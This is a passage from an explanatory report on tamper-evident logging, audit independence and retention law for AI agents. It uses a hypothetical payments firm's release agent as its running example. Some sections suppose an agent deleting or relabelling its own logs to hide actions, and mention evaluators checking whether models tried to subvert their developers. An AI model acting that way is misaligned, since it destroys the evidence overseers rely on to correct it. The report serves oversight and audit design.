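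*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) used a public blockchain as the witness. Many parties maintain this shared ledger, so two companies in a dispute need not have agreed beforehand on whom to trust. The system posted one digest for every 100 events, at $2.30 per 100,000 events. If the payments firm's agent makes 400 tool calls a day, the firm would pay about $3.40 a year to post a digest roughly every six hours, or about $20 a year to post one every hour.

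Few firms need a blockchain to protect records from their own administrators. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain in write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. They say an ordinary timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler for two parties that already agree on an auditor.

In the paper's tests, the full system detected every edit, deletion, reordering and split into conflicting histories, with no false alarms. The mathematics largely guarantees this result, and the tests used mostly artificial workloads. Two other limits would remain even with more frequent notes. If the firm destroys the entries, the public digest proves that something existed, but nobody can recover it. The system also does not guarantee that every event reaches the recorder.

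### Forward-secure logs

If the witness receives a digest every hour, an intruder can rewrite up to an hour of entries before the witness has a digest of them. Forward-secure logs reduce this risk. Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee described the idea in the late 1990s, and Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey built a logging scheme on the same principle around the same time.

The logging machine starts with a secret key, k₁, and someone keeps a copy elsewhere. For each entry, the machine:

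1. uses the current key to compute a tag, a short code that depends on both the key and the entry;
2. computes the next key as a digest of the current one, kᵢ₊₁ = H(kᵢ);
3. erases the current key.

An intruder who takes over just before entry 1,000 finds k₁₀₀₀. He can compute every later key, but he can't work backwards to k₉₉₉, so he can't produce a valid tag for an altered earlier entry. He could delete the last ten entries, but a new entry tagged with k₁₀₀₀ would leave an obvious gap after entry 989. To avoid the gap, he would have to stop logging, and someone may notice that.

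The scheme gives no assurance about entries written after the takeover, because the intruder has a valid key and can write whatever he likes. Bindschaedler and colleagues attribute this limit to Schneier and Kelsey and accept it for their own system.

This makes forward security a better defence against intruders than against administrators. An administrator who set up the machine may have kept k₁, which would let her forge every entry. She might also restore an old key from a backup. Anyone who can check tags with k₁ can also forge them, so an auditor who uses it needs to be trusted too. The payments firm could exclude the key from backups and have an outside auditor generate and install it while the custodian watches. Even then, the administrator could write false entries from the first day.

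### Tree-based logs and short proofs

In a plain chain, an auditor can check an old entry against the witness's note only by recomputing every later link up to that note. A tree-based log makes this check much quicker. It combines the entries' digests in pairs, then does the same with the results until a single digest, the root, remains.

With four entries whose digests are a, b, c and d:

root = H(H(a, b), H(c, d))

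To prove that the third entry belongs to the log, the firm supplies that entry, the digest d and the combined digest H(a, b). The auditor computes c from the entry, combines it with d, combines the result with H(a, b), and compares the answer with the root that the witness stored. She doesn't need to see the other entries.

Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach adapted such trees to growing logs in 2009, adding a second kind of proof, which shows that a newer log still contains an older one unchanged. When this log had two entries, its root was H(a, b). The firm can now supply H(c, d), and the auditor checks that combining it with the old root gives the new root. If someone had altered either of the first two entries since, the result would not match.

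The proofs stay short because each extra level of the tree doubles the number of entries it can hold. At 400 tool calls a day, the payments firm's agent produces 146,000 entries a year. A proof for any one of them needs at most 18 digests, or 576 bytes with SHA-256. If a customer disputed a charge, the firm could give her the relevant entry and a proof that it had been in the log all along, without disclosing anyone else's data.

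### Recording an action before it runs

Chains, trees and locks protect only the entries that somebody wrote. Muruaga, an independent researcher, proposes refusing any action whose record isn't safely stored first. The agent reaches its tools through a gateway, a program that checks every tool call:

1. The agent proposes an action.
2. The gateway checks that the agent has permission and that the log is reachable.
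3. It commits an entry with the action, its parameters, who requested it, the policy version and the decision.
4. Only then does it pass the action to the tool.

If the gateway cannot reach the log, it refuses the action. The gateway should also wait for confirmation that the entry was saved, because Jing's ledger lost entries when several processes wrote to it at once.

An entry committed before an action runs can't contain the result, so the gateway has to write a second entry afterwards. If a tool crashes in between, the log will show an approved action that may or may not have taken effect. An incomplete record like this is still far more useful to an investigator than an action with no entry.

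Muruaga measured a delay of 0.24 milliseconds or less for 99% of permission checks, on an idle machine and excluding network time. The main drawback is that the release agent can do nothing while the log store is down. A store that works 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year, and during an outage the agent could not roll back the release that was charging customers twice.

If the firm let the agent continue without a log during an outage, anyone who wanted an unrecorded action would only have to disable the log first. Adding a second log store is safer. If each store works 99.9% of the time and their failures are unrelated, both will be down at once for about 32 seconds a year. During those seconds, the engineer on duty could have permission to roll back a release by hand, using an account whose activity the cloud provider logs separately.

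This design depends heavily on the gateway. Muruaga's threat model assumes that the attacker can't compromise the gateway or the log, but an administrator might compromise either. She could open another route to the payments service, and actions taken through it would leave no entry in the gateway's log. To find them, an auditor would have to compare that log with the cloud provider's.

An entry can also be authentic but incomplete. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* describes a company that monitored 3,413 public web addresses and had to exclude 82 because it might have read only part of the response. For 74 of these, it had received exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the most its software would read. A digest of a truncated response is correct, and a witness could confirm it, but it covers only the beginning. The paper therefore recommends that each important record state whether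 the observation finished, what it was drawn from, and what was left out and why. The payments firm's collector should do this whenever it shortens a tool's output.

### How independent is the evidence?

A developer that investigates its own model controls most of the evidence. Even if the developer is honest, outsiders such as METR cannot confirm that it showed them everything.

In July 2026, more than 100 contributors from AI companies, governments, universities and civil society published a research agenda with ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Under its auditability principle, authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions during and after its work. The agenda makes developers responsible for building the logging, and deployers, the organisations that use the agents, responsible for protecting the logs and making them tamper-evident.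 At the payments firm, the people protecting the logs could then be the same administrators who might want to alter them. "Authorised parties" could include an outside auditor, or it could mean only the firm's own staff.

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, from September 2026, offers a more specific test. It grades an audit from 0 to 3 on three scales:

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor's AI shares with the audited agent | Who could still falsify the evidence undetected |
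|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators | The same model, tools and hosting | The agent |
| 1 | Another team in the same reporting line | Tools, safeguards or hosting, with a different model version | The operator, the host or the provider |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited party pays | At most a cloud platform | A provider that invents records before committing them |
| 3 | A third party, such as a regulator, that appoints and pays the auditor | No AI component, and no route to the data | Someone who has broken the secure hardware |

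The overall grade is the lowest of the three, because anyone seeking an undeserved good result needs to defeat only one part of the audit. Evidence reaches grade 2 if the system signs its records and an outside witness holds digests of them. Grade 3 also requires secure hardware that can prove which program produced the records.

If OpenAI's transcripts were ordinary provider logs, METR's investigation would score at most 1 overall, however independent METR was. Such a score would mean that OpenAI could have altered the evidence without METR noticing, not that the findings were wrong.

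The paper also models how often different audits would catch and report a fault. In the model, a regulator-appointed auditor who has entirely separate technology but reads ordinary provider logs catches none of the cases in which an operator has rewritten a log. An internal team with equally separate technology and tamper-evident records catches and reports 60% of them. The 60% is the rate at which the paper assumes an internal team reports what it finds. The zero doesn't depend on that assumption, because a rewritten provider log in the model leaves no sign of the change. In practice, an auditor might still learn of the change from a witness or a second record.

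A firm with a limited budget should therefore improve its evidence before hiring a more prestigious auditor. But the grades are too coarse to compare audits precisely. The internal team in this example has an overall grade of only 1, yet its worst case is better than the worst case under the paper's minimum for high-risk systems, which is grade 2 on every scale.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that each leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would verify that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*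 reports that Anthropic committed to this on its own and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said OpenAI would do it too.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the assessment, they get access to model checkpoints (saved versions of a model), source code, training data, monitoring systems and staff. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi praises the choice of assessors but argues that their access falls short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under a voluntary White House accord and did not mention the pledge.

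Apollo will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It will assess, among other claims, whether OpenAI's models have not attempted to subvert their developers during internal use. Confirming that something never happened requires complete records. Apollo can examine monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged, but it won't find an attempt there that nobody recorded.

Evaluators who are present while a model is being trained have an advantage over investigators who arrive after an incident, because the company has less time to change anything before they look. But read access to a record doesn't prevent someone else from deleting it. The evaluators could also act as witnesses by taking away a copy of the main logs' entry count and latest digest each day. Those few dozen bytes would be enough to show later whether the company had altered the entries they covered.

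### The Illinois audits

Illinois enacted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as the first US state law to require independent safety audits of the most advanced models. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), large developers must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act and assesses its internal compliance controls.

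The auditor must have access to all necessary materials, according to DLA Piper (2026). These could include an agent's logs if the auditor needs them to test a control. But an annual auditor can read only the logs that still exist, so if a developer kept a log for 30 days, the auditor would see about a twelfth of the year. A compliance audit is also unlikely to reveal one altered transcript unless the auditor compares the log with digests that someone else has kept.

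The state may see less than the auditor. DLA Piper finds no provision giving any state body an explicit right to the unredacted report. The developer must keep that report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards, so the audited company holds the full findings about itself. An outside witness could hold a digest of each report, which would let the state detect later changes if it ever obtained a copy of the report.

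On the September scale, the Illinois auditors would score at most 2 for who controls them, because the developers hire them. The Act would not directly help the payments firm's customers, because it applies to companies that develop frontier models, not firms that use them.

### Confidentiality and security

Developers can reasonably object that these records contain trade secrets and customers' data. Apollo's terms accommodate this by letting OpenAI request the redaction of confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions. OpenAI cannot request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can disclose that OpenAI declined to attest. Readers will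 therefore know that something is missing, but they may have to trust the conclusion without seeing the evidence for it.

Disclosing one entry at a time can reduce the conflict. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt every event under its own key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand can receive three keys and read only those events. This requires the developer to cooperate by choosing and supplying the keys. If a court compelled the developer to hand over the key for a whole batch, the recipient could read every event in that batch.

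Their recorder also leaves out the model's written reasoning, partly for intellectual property and privacy reasons, and partly because a provider's contract may prohibit logging it. That protects the developer, but an investigator would lose the record most likely to explain why an agent acted.

Security is a more serious objection to outside custody. Every extra copy of a log is another target for thieves, and an outsider with an employee's access can misuse it or have it stolen. Illinois deals with this by requiring auditors to follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules. But if those rules also determine which machines an auditor may use and what she may take away, the developer regains some control over the evidence. A witness avoids the problem because it holds only digests, but it cannot judge what the records mean or replace them if someone deletes them.

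The payments firm could instead give an outside custodian an encrypted copy. If only the firm had the key, it could make the copy unreadable by deleting the key, but a custodian with the key could read customers' data. The firm could avoid both problems by splitting the key into three parts, for itself, the custodian and the auditor, so that any two of them could decrypt the copy together. The custodian and the auditor could still collude to read it, so the firm should choose organisations with no business ties to each other.

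## Which records must be kept, and which must be deleted?

A custodian, inside or outside the firm, needs to know how long to keep each record. Some laws set a minimum period, while data protection law requires a firm to delete personal data it no longer needs. The same transcript can fall under both. Suppose the payments firm is based in the European Union and also has customers in the United States.

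### Duties to keep under the EU AI Act

The AI Act's record-keeping duties mostly apply to "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because of their use, such as screening job applicants or assessing people's credit (Annex III of the Act). Others are safety components of regulated products such as lifts and medical devices (Annex I). A provider develops a system and puts it on the market, and a deployer uses it.

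| Article | Who has the duty | What they have to do | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can log events automatically | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 18 | Provider | Keep the system's documentation for 10 years after its release | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 19 | Provider | Keep automatic logs under its control for at least six months | December 2027 or August 2028 |
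| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep automatic logs under its control for at least six months | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 73(6) | Provider | After a serious incident, inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later study of the causes | August 2026 |

Article 12 mostly lets the provider decide what to log. It sets a minimum only for remote biometric identification, according to the European Commission's *Article 12*. Those logs must include the times of each use, the database searched, the inputs that produced a match and the people who verified the results. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 18 Documentation Keeping* lists the records covered by the ten-year duty as technical documentation, quality management and certification papers, none of which would show what a system did on a particular day.

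Providers and deployers must each keep logs for at least six months, but only the logs they control. If a deployer holds the action log and the provider holds the transcripts, each must keep its own part. A deployer that gives its logs to an outside custodian should write the six-month minimum into the contract, so that neither can claim the other was responsible. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, financial institutions keep these logs as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires.

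The later dates come from an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, which is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Annex III systems were due to comply by 2 August 2026 and Annex I systems a year later, as FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows. The Omnibus moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original Annex III deadline. The lawmakers said they moved the dates because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

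Systems already on the market or in service when the duties begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change. A company could therefore release an agent in November 2027 and run it for years without the logs that newer systems must keep, although replacing the model inside it might count as a significant change.

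The Omnibus did not postpone Article 73, and the European Commission had already told providers to expect it to apply from August 2026. But the article applies to high-risk systems, and the provisions that classify systems as high-risk were postponed. A provider could argue that no system is legally high-risk yet, so the incident duty in Article 73 does not yet apply to any system.

The European Commission's *Article 73* gives the provider up to 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 if someone has died, and 2 for a widespread infringement or one class of especially disruptive incidents. The provider must also investigate. If the investigation would alter the AI system in a way that could affect the authorities' findings, the provider must inform them first, but it doesn't need their permission. A scheduled deletion of logs is not an investigation, and the logs may not count as part of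 the system, so scheduled deletions could continue to destroy evidence unless someone stops them.

The payments firm's release agent is probably not high-risk. It doesn't assess anyone's credit, and according to the Omnibus's recitals, a system intended solely for automation or service efficiency does not perform a safety function. The firm's duties come mainly from financial law. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to most financial firms since January 2025 and requires them to record every incident involving their information systems. Its detailed rules, in Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774, let each firm choose how long to keep its logs, taking into account the logs' purpose and the firm's risks.

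### Duties to keep under US law

The US Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 17a-4 applies to firms that trade securities. They must keep many of their records for three or six years, depending on the type. For electronic records, a firm can choose between two methods:

- **Write-once storage.** It has to protect the record for the whole of the required period.
- **An audit trail.** The system keeps every change and deletion, with its time and, where applicable, the identity of the person who made it. It must be possible to recreate the original.

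Until the SEC amended the rule in 2022, write-once storage was the only option. An audit trail is easier to fit into ordinary software, but it protects the record only if the people who can change the record can't also change the trail. The rule covers an agent's log only if the log belongs to a listed category, such as orders or business communications.

Other US rules apply to any company that expects a lawsuit. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a court can act if a party loses electronic information it should have preserved because it didn't take reasonable steps to keep it, and the information cannot be restored or replaced. If the loss harms the other side, the court can order measures to repair that harm. It can impose the most severe penalties, such as telling the jury to assume that the lost information was unfavourable, only if it finds that the party intended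 to deprive its opponent of the evidence.

A criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. § 1519, also requires intent. Anyone who knowingly destroys or falsifies a record to obstruct a federal investigation can go to prison for up to 20 years. An engineer who told an agent to wipe a log for that purpose could be guilty. If the agent wiped the log without being told to, it would be hard to show that any person had that intent. A civil court might still decide that a firm had not taken reasonable steps to preserve records if it let an agent delete the only log.

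Firms use legal holds to comply with rules like these. Suppose a US customer threatens to sue over the double charge. The payments firm's lawyer lists the relevant records: the release's transcript and action log, the approvals, and the agent's settings that day. The custodian places a hold on them. The operator, who may be the person at fault, can ask to add records to the hold but can't remove any. Only the lawyer can end the hold, and the custodian records who ended it and when.

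The state laws on advanced AI models add little. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, lets developers redact trade secrets and other sensitive information from the safety documents they publish, but they must keep the unredacted information for five years. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As passed by the legislature in June 2025, the bill would have required large developers to keep detailed test results for as long as they deployed a model and for five years afterwards, but the governor then negotiated amendments that replaced much of it with provisions modelled on California's. Both laws target developers of the most advanced models, so neither would set how long the payments firm must keep its agent's logs.

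### Retention without separation

A company could satisfy the AI Act's retention articles while giving its agent full power over the logs, as long as the logs were still there after six months. Article 12 requires a system to be capable of logging, but doesn't specify who may alter or delete the logs. Articles 19 and 26(6) impose duties on the company as a whole. The company would break the law if the agent deleted a log early, but not merely by giving the agent permission to delete it.

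Rule 17a-4 comes a little closer to separating authority over records from authority over deployments. A securities firm must designate a senior executive or an outside party who has access to its electronic records and agrees to provide them to regulators. This makes it harder for the firm to withhold a record. But the executive doesn't have to be independent of the business the records describe, and could be responsible for the agent that wrote them.

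DORA's detailed rules go furthest. They require firms to protect logs against tampering, deletion and unauthorised access, and to separate duties so that nobody holds a combination of access rights that could get around a control. Authority over both the release agent and its logs is arguably such a combination, but the rules do not name it, so a supervisor would have to argue the point. For most companies outside finance, separating the two kinds of authority is a way to comply with retention law, not a legal duty in itself.

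### Duties to delete

Under the storage limitation principle in Article 5 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a firm may keep personal data in identifiable form only for as long as its purpose requires. The payments firm therefore has to be able to explain why it keeps transcripts for 400 days and not 200, and the possibility that it might need them one day is not enough.

Article 17 gives people a right to erasure, but only on certain grounds. The main ones are that the firm no longer needs the data, that the person has withdrawn consent on which the firm relied, that she has successfully objected to the processing, or that the processing was unlawful. Even then, the firm can keep data to the extent necessary for specific purposes. Two of the exceptions are especially relevant to an agent's records:

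- **Legal obligations.** The firm can keep what EU or member state law requires it to process.
- **Legal claims.** The firm can keep what it needs to bring, pursue or defend a claim.

An internal investigation is not one of the listed exceptions, so a firm with an open incident has to show that it still needs the data for the original purpose or that one of those exceptions applies.

The AI Act and the GDPR each make an exception for the other. The six-month minimum in Article 26(6) of the AI Act applies unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. The GDPR's right to erasure has an exception for legal obligations, which would include the six-month minimum. The amended AI Act leaves the GDPR unaffected apart from named exceptions, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), but that doesn't settle whether the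 six-month minimum or the right to erasure prevails. The safest course is to keep the log for six months with as little personal data in it as possible, which is unlikely to break either law.

### The order to preserve ChatGPT conversations

The conflict became public in *The New York Times v. OpenAI*, a copyright case in federal court in New York. When a user deleted a ChatGPT conversation, OpenAI normally erased it from its systems within 30 days. The *Times* and other publishers argued that the deleted conversations might contain evidence of infringement, such as ChatGPT reproducing their articles. They also suggested that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might be more likely to delete their conversations.

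On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve and segregate all output log data that it would otherwise delete, until the court decided otherwise. The order applied even where a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it. According to OpenAI, it affected ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team users and most customers of its API. It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu, or API customers with agreements under which OpenAI stored none of their data.

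OpenAI objected that the order broke its promises to users, most of whom had nothing to do with the case. It also argued that the publishers were only guessing that the deleted conversations contained evidence. District Judge Sidney Stein rejected the objection in June. OpenAI stored the data separately and said that only a small, audited legal and security team could access it, and only to meet its legal obligations.

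The parties agreed to end the order, and Judge Wang approved the agreement on 9 October 2025. OpenAI's duty to preserve newly deleted data had ended on 26 September, after about four and a half months. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already preserved under the order and continue preserving conversations from accounts the publishers had flagged.

OpenAI had a good argument that saving every conversation was disproportionate. If a court can't tell which deleted conversations matter, the only way to be sure of saving the relevant ones is to save them all, which harms everyone else's privacy. But the publishers couldn't examine a sample of deleted conversations to show that they contained evidence, because the conversations no longer existed. A record of what OpenAI had deleted, without the text of the conversations, might have let the court order something narrower, though it would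 not have shown whether a conversation contained a newspaper article.

The order also raised a problem for European users' data, because the GDPR's exception for legal obligations covers only duties under EU or member state law. An American court order alone does not qualify. OpenAI could have relied on the exception for legal claims, but only for data necessary to the case, and the order covered much more.

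### Separate streams and redaction

A firm can reduce the conflict by keeping less personal data in the records it needs longest. The payments firm currently keeps its action log and full transcripts for 400 days. It could keep the action log, which holds little personal data, for the full 400 days and delete transcripts after 90 days unless they are on hold. At 300 transcripts a day, it would then store about 27,000 transcripts instead of 120,000. Log entries and transcripts from the same run would share a run number so that an investigator could match them.

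With the shorter period, if a fault is discovered after four months, the firm can still find out which command caused it, but not what information the agent had at the time. The firm might therefore keep transcripts longer for releases that change the charging code.

The custodian writes the sorting rules, and neither the agent nor its operator can change them. Otherwise the agent could delete an embarrassing action-log entry 310 days early by labelling it as part of a transcript.

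The firm can also redact personal data before storing it. When the agent reads a customer's details, the log collector replaces her name with a random code, such as C-7041, and stores the match between name and code in a separate table. Investigators can follow C-7041 through the logs without knowing who she is. Under the GDPR, this is pseudonymisation, and the coded entries are still personal data for the firm because it has the table. A thief who took only the logs would learn much less.

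If a filter redacts log entries as they are written, the redaction can't be undone unless the firm keeps the originals. An operator who controlled the filter could set it to remove failed tests along with customers' names, and the log would never contain the failures. The filter should therefore run in the custodian's log collector. Each redacted entry should show the kind of information removed and the filter's version, so that an auditor can distinguish a missing name from a missing error message.

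### Digests and destroyed keys

The payments firm keeps the digest of every record it deletes, which may not protect the person if the record is short. Suppose an old log entry contained only a 16-digit payment card number. The first six digits identify the bank and the last is a check digit, which leaves nine unknown digits, or a billion possible numbers. A modern graphics card can compute all their digests within about a second and find the match.

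The remedy is to add a long random number, called a salt, to each entry before computing the digest:

D = H(s, t)

Here t is the entry, s is its salt and H is the function that computes digests. The firm stores s with the entry and deletes both together. Afterwards, someone who guesses the right card number can't confirm it without s. If a complete old copy turns up in a backup, the firm can still check it against the digest, because the copy includes the salt.

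Outsiders may be able to hold such digests without acquiring duties under the GDPR. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that pseudonymised data is not necessarily personal data for someone who has no reasonable means of identifying the people concerned. A witness that receives only salted digests is probably in that position. The custodian's software has to compute each digest while the entry exists, because an operator who supplied the digest after the deletion could base it on an invented entry.

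Write-once storage needs another method, because the firm can't delete a single customer's data from it early. Instead, the firm gives each customer p her own random key, Kₚ, and stores every passage x about her in encrypted form:

c = Enc(Kₚ, x)

When the firm destroys Kₚ, every passage encrypted under it becomes unreadable, including those in backups and write-once storage. The encrypted text c stays where it is, so the log's hash chain still passes its checks if it was computed from c.

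Destroying a key is quick, but the method has several conditions. A passage about two customers must be split, or destroying one person's key will erase information about the other. The keys must be random, because if the firm calculated them from a master key and a customer number, anyone with the master key could recreate a destroyed one. The firm also needs backups of the keys, since losing the keys by accident would make all the passages unreadable. An erasure is not complete until those backups have expired. In its 2018 guidance on blockchains, France's data protection authority, the CNIL, accepted that making data practically inaccessible comes close to erasing it, but left open whether the two are equivalent.

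Key destruction also makes the rule about separate authority more important. If each key is 32 bytes long, the keys for 200,000 customers fit in a 6.4-megabyte file. Anyone who deleted that file would make those customers' records unreadable, even if the log store itself were locked. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) proposes software that classifies agents' actions by their effects. The software automatically lets agents add log entries, but it allows an irreversible deletion only if the estimated risk fits a preset budget. Otherwise, it just records what the agent proposed. A budget makes sense for refunds, where a firm can put a price on a mistake. For customer keys, the payments firm should always have the software record the proposed deletion without carrying it out, because the firm cannot estimate what a piece of evidence is worth before anyone has read it.

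### An erasure request during an open incident

Suppose the payments firm has adopted all four methods. Ten days after the faulty release, a customer in Lyon who was charged twice gets her refund, closes her account and asks the firm to erase everything it has about her. The investigation is still open, and other customers have threatened to sue. The firm has a month to tell her what it has done, and can take two more months if the request is complex.

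The release agent searches the records for her code and finds passages in nine places. It can propose what to delete, but has no access to the keys. The operator doesn't decide either, because his release is under investigation. If he had authority over the records, he could use her request to destroy the transcript that would show what went wrong, and describe the deletion as compliance with the GDPR.

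The custodian compares the nine passages with the legal hold and proposes the following:

| Record | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Two passages on her double charge, in the faulty release's transcript | Keep, with access only for the investigation and claims | Evidence of how the fault affected customers |
| One passage in the same transcript with her phone number | Erase | Nobody needs the number to explain the charge |
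| Four passages in older transcripts | Erase | No hold covers them, and the firm no longer needs them |
| Two action-log entries about her double charge | Keep in coded form | They show which command caused the charge |

Her payment history is business data, which this table doesn't cover. Anti-money-laundering law generally requires the firm to keep it for five years after a customer leaves.

Some of the evidence may also be useful to her. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that people should be able to contest what an agent did with their authority. If she finds that the refund was too small, or that the second charge caused her bank to add a fee, she would need the same passages to prove it. The firm should explain this in its reply, because she may not have realised that she was asking it to delete evidence she could use.

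Destroying the customer's key would also destroy the two passages in the transcript that the firm has to keep, so the custodian's software first copies them under a new key that belongs to the legal hold. It records digests of the originals and the copies so that an auditor can confirm they match. It does the same with the row that links her name to her code, since a court might need to know whom the action log refers to. Once the approver has reviewed the list and agreed, the deletion account removes the customer's key, and the other five passages become unreadable in every copy.

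The firm has a month to respond to an erasure request, but its usual recovery period is 120 days. With the approver's agreement, it therefore shortens the period to 14 days for these requests, and the auditor checks each deletion within that time instead of waiting for her quarterly review. The key backups expire seven days later. If the custodian and the approver finish their work within the first week, the erasure is complete before the month is up.

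The GDPR has its own separation rule. Many firms must appoint a data protection officer to advise on compliance, and Article 38 prohibits giving that officer other duties that create a conflict of interest. The payments firm's officer can advise on the request and check the reply, but she should not be the custodian, because she would then be supervising her own decisions about how long to keep people's data.

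The reply tells the customer which categories of data the firm has erased, what it has kept and why, and that she can complain to the data protection authority or go to court. The custodian enters the kept passages in the hold register with a review date, so that the firm doesn't keep them indefinitely just because someone forgot to end the hold. When the lawyer ends the hold, the custodian requests the destruction of the hold key, and the approver has to agree to that as well.
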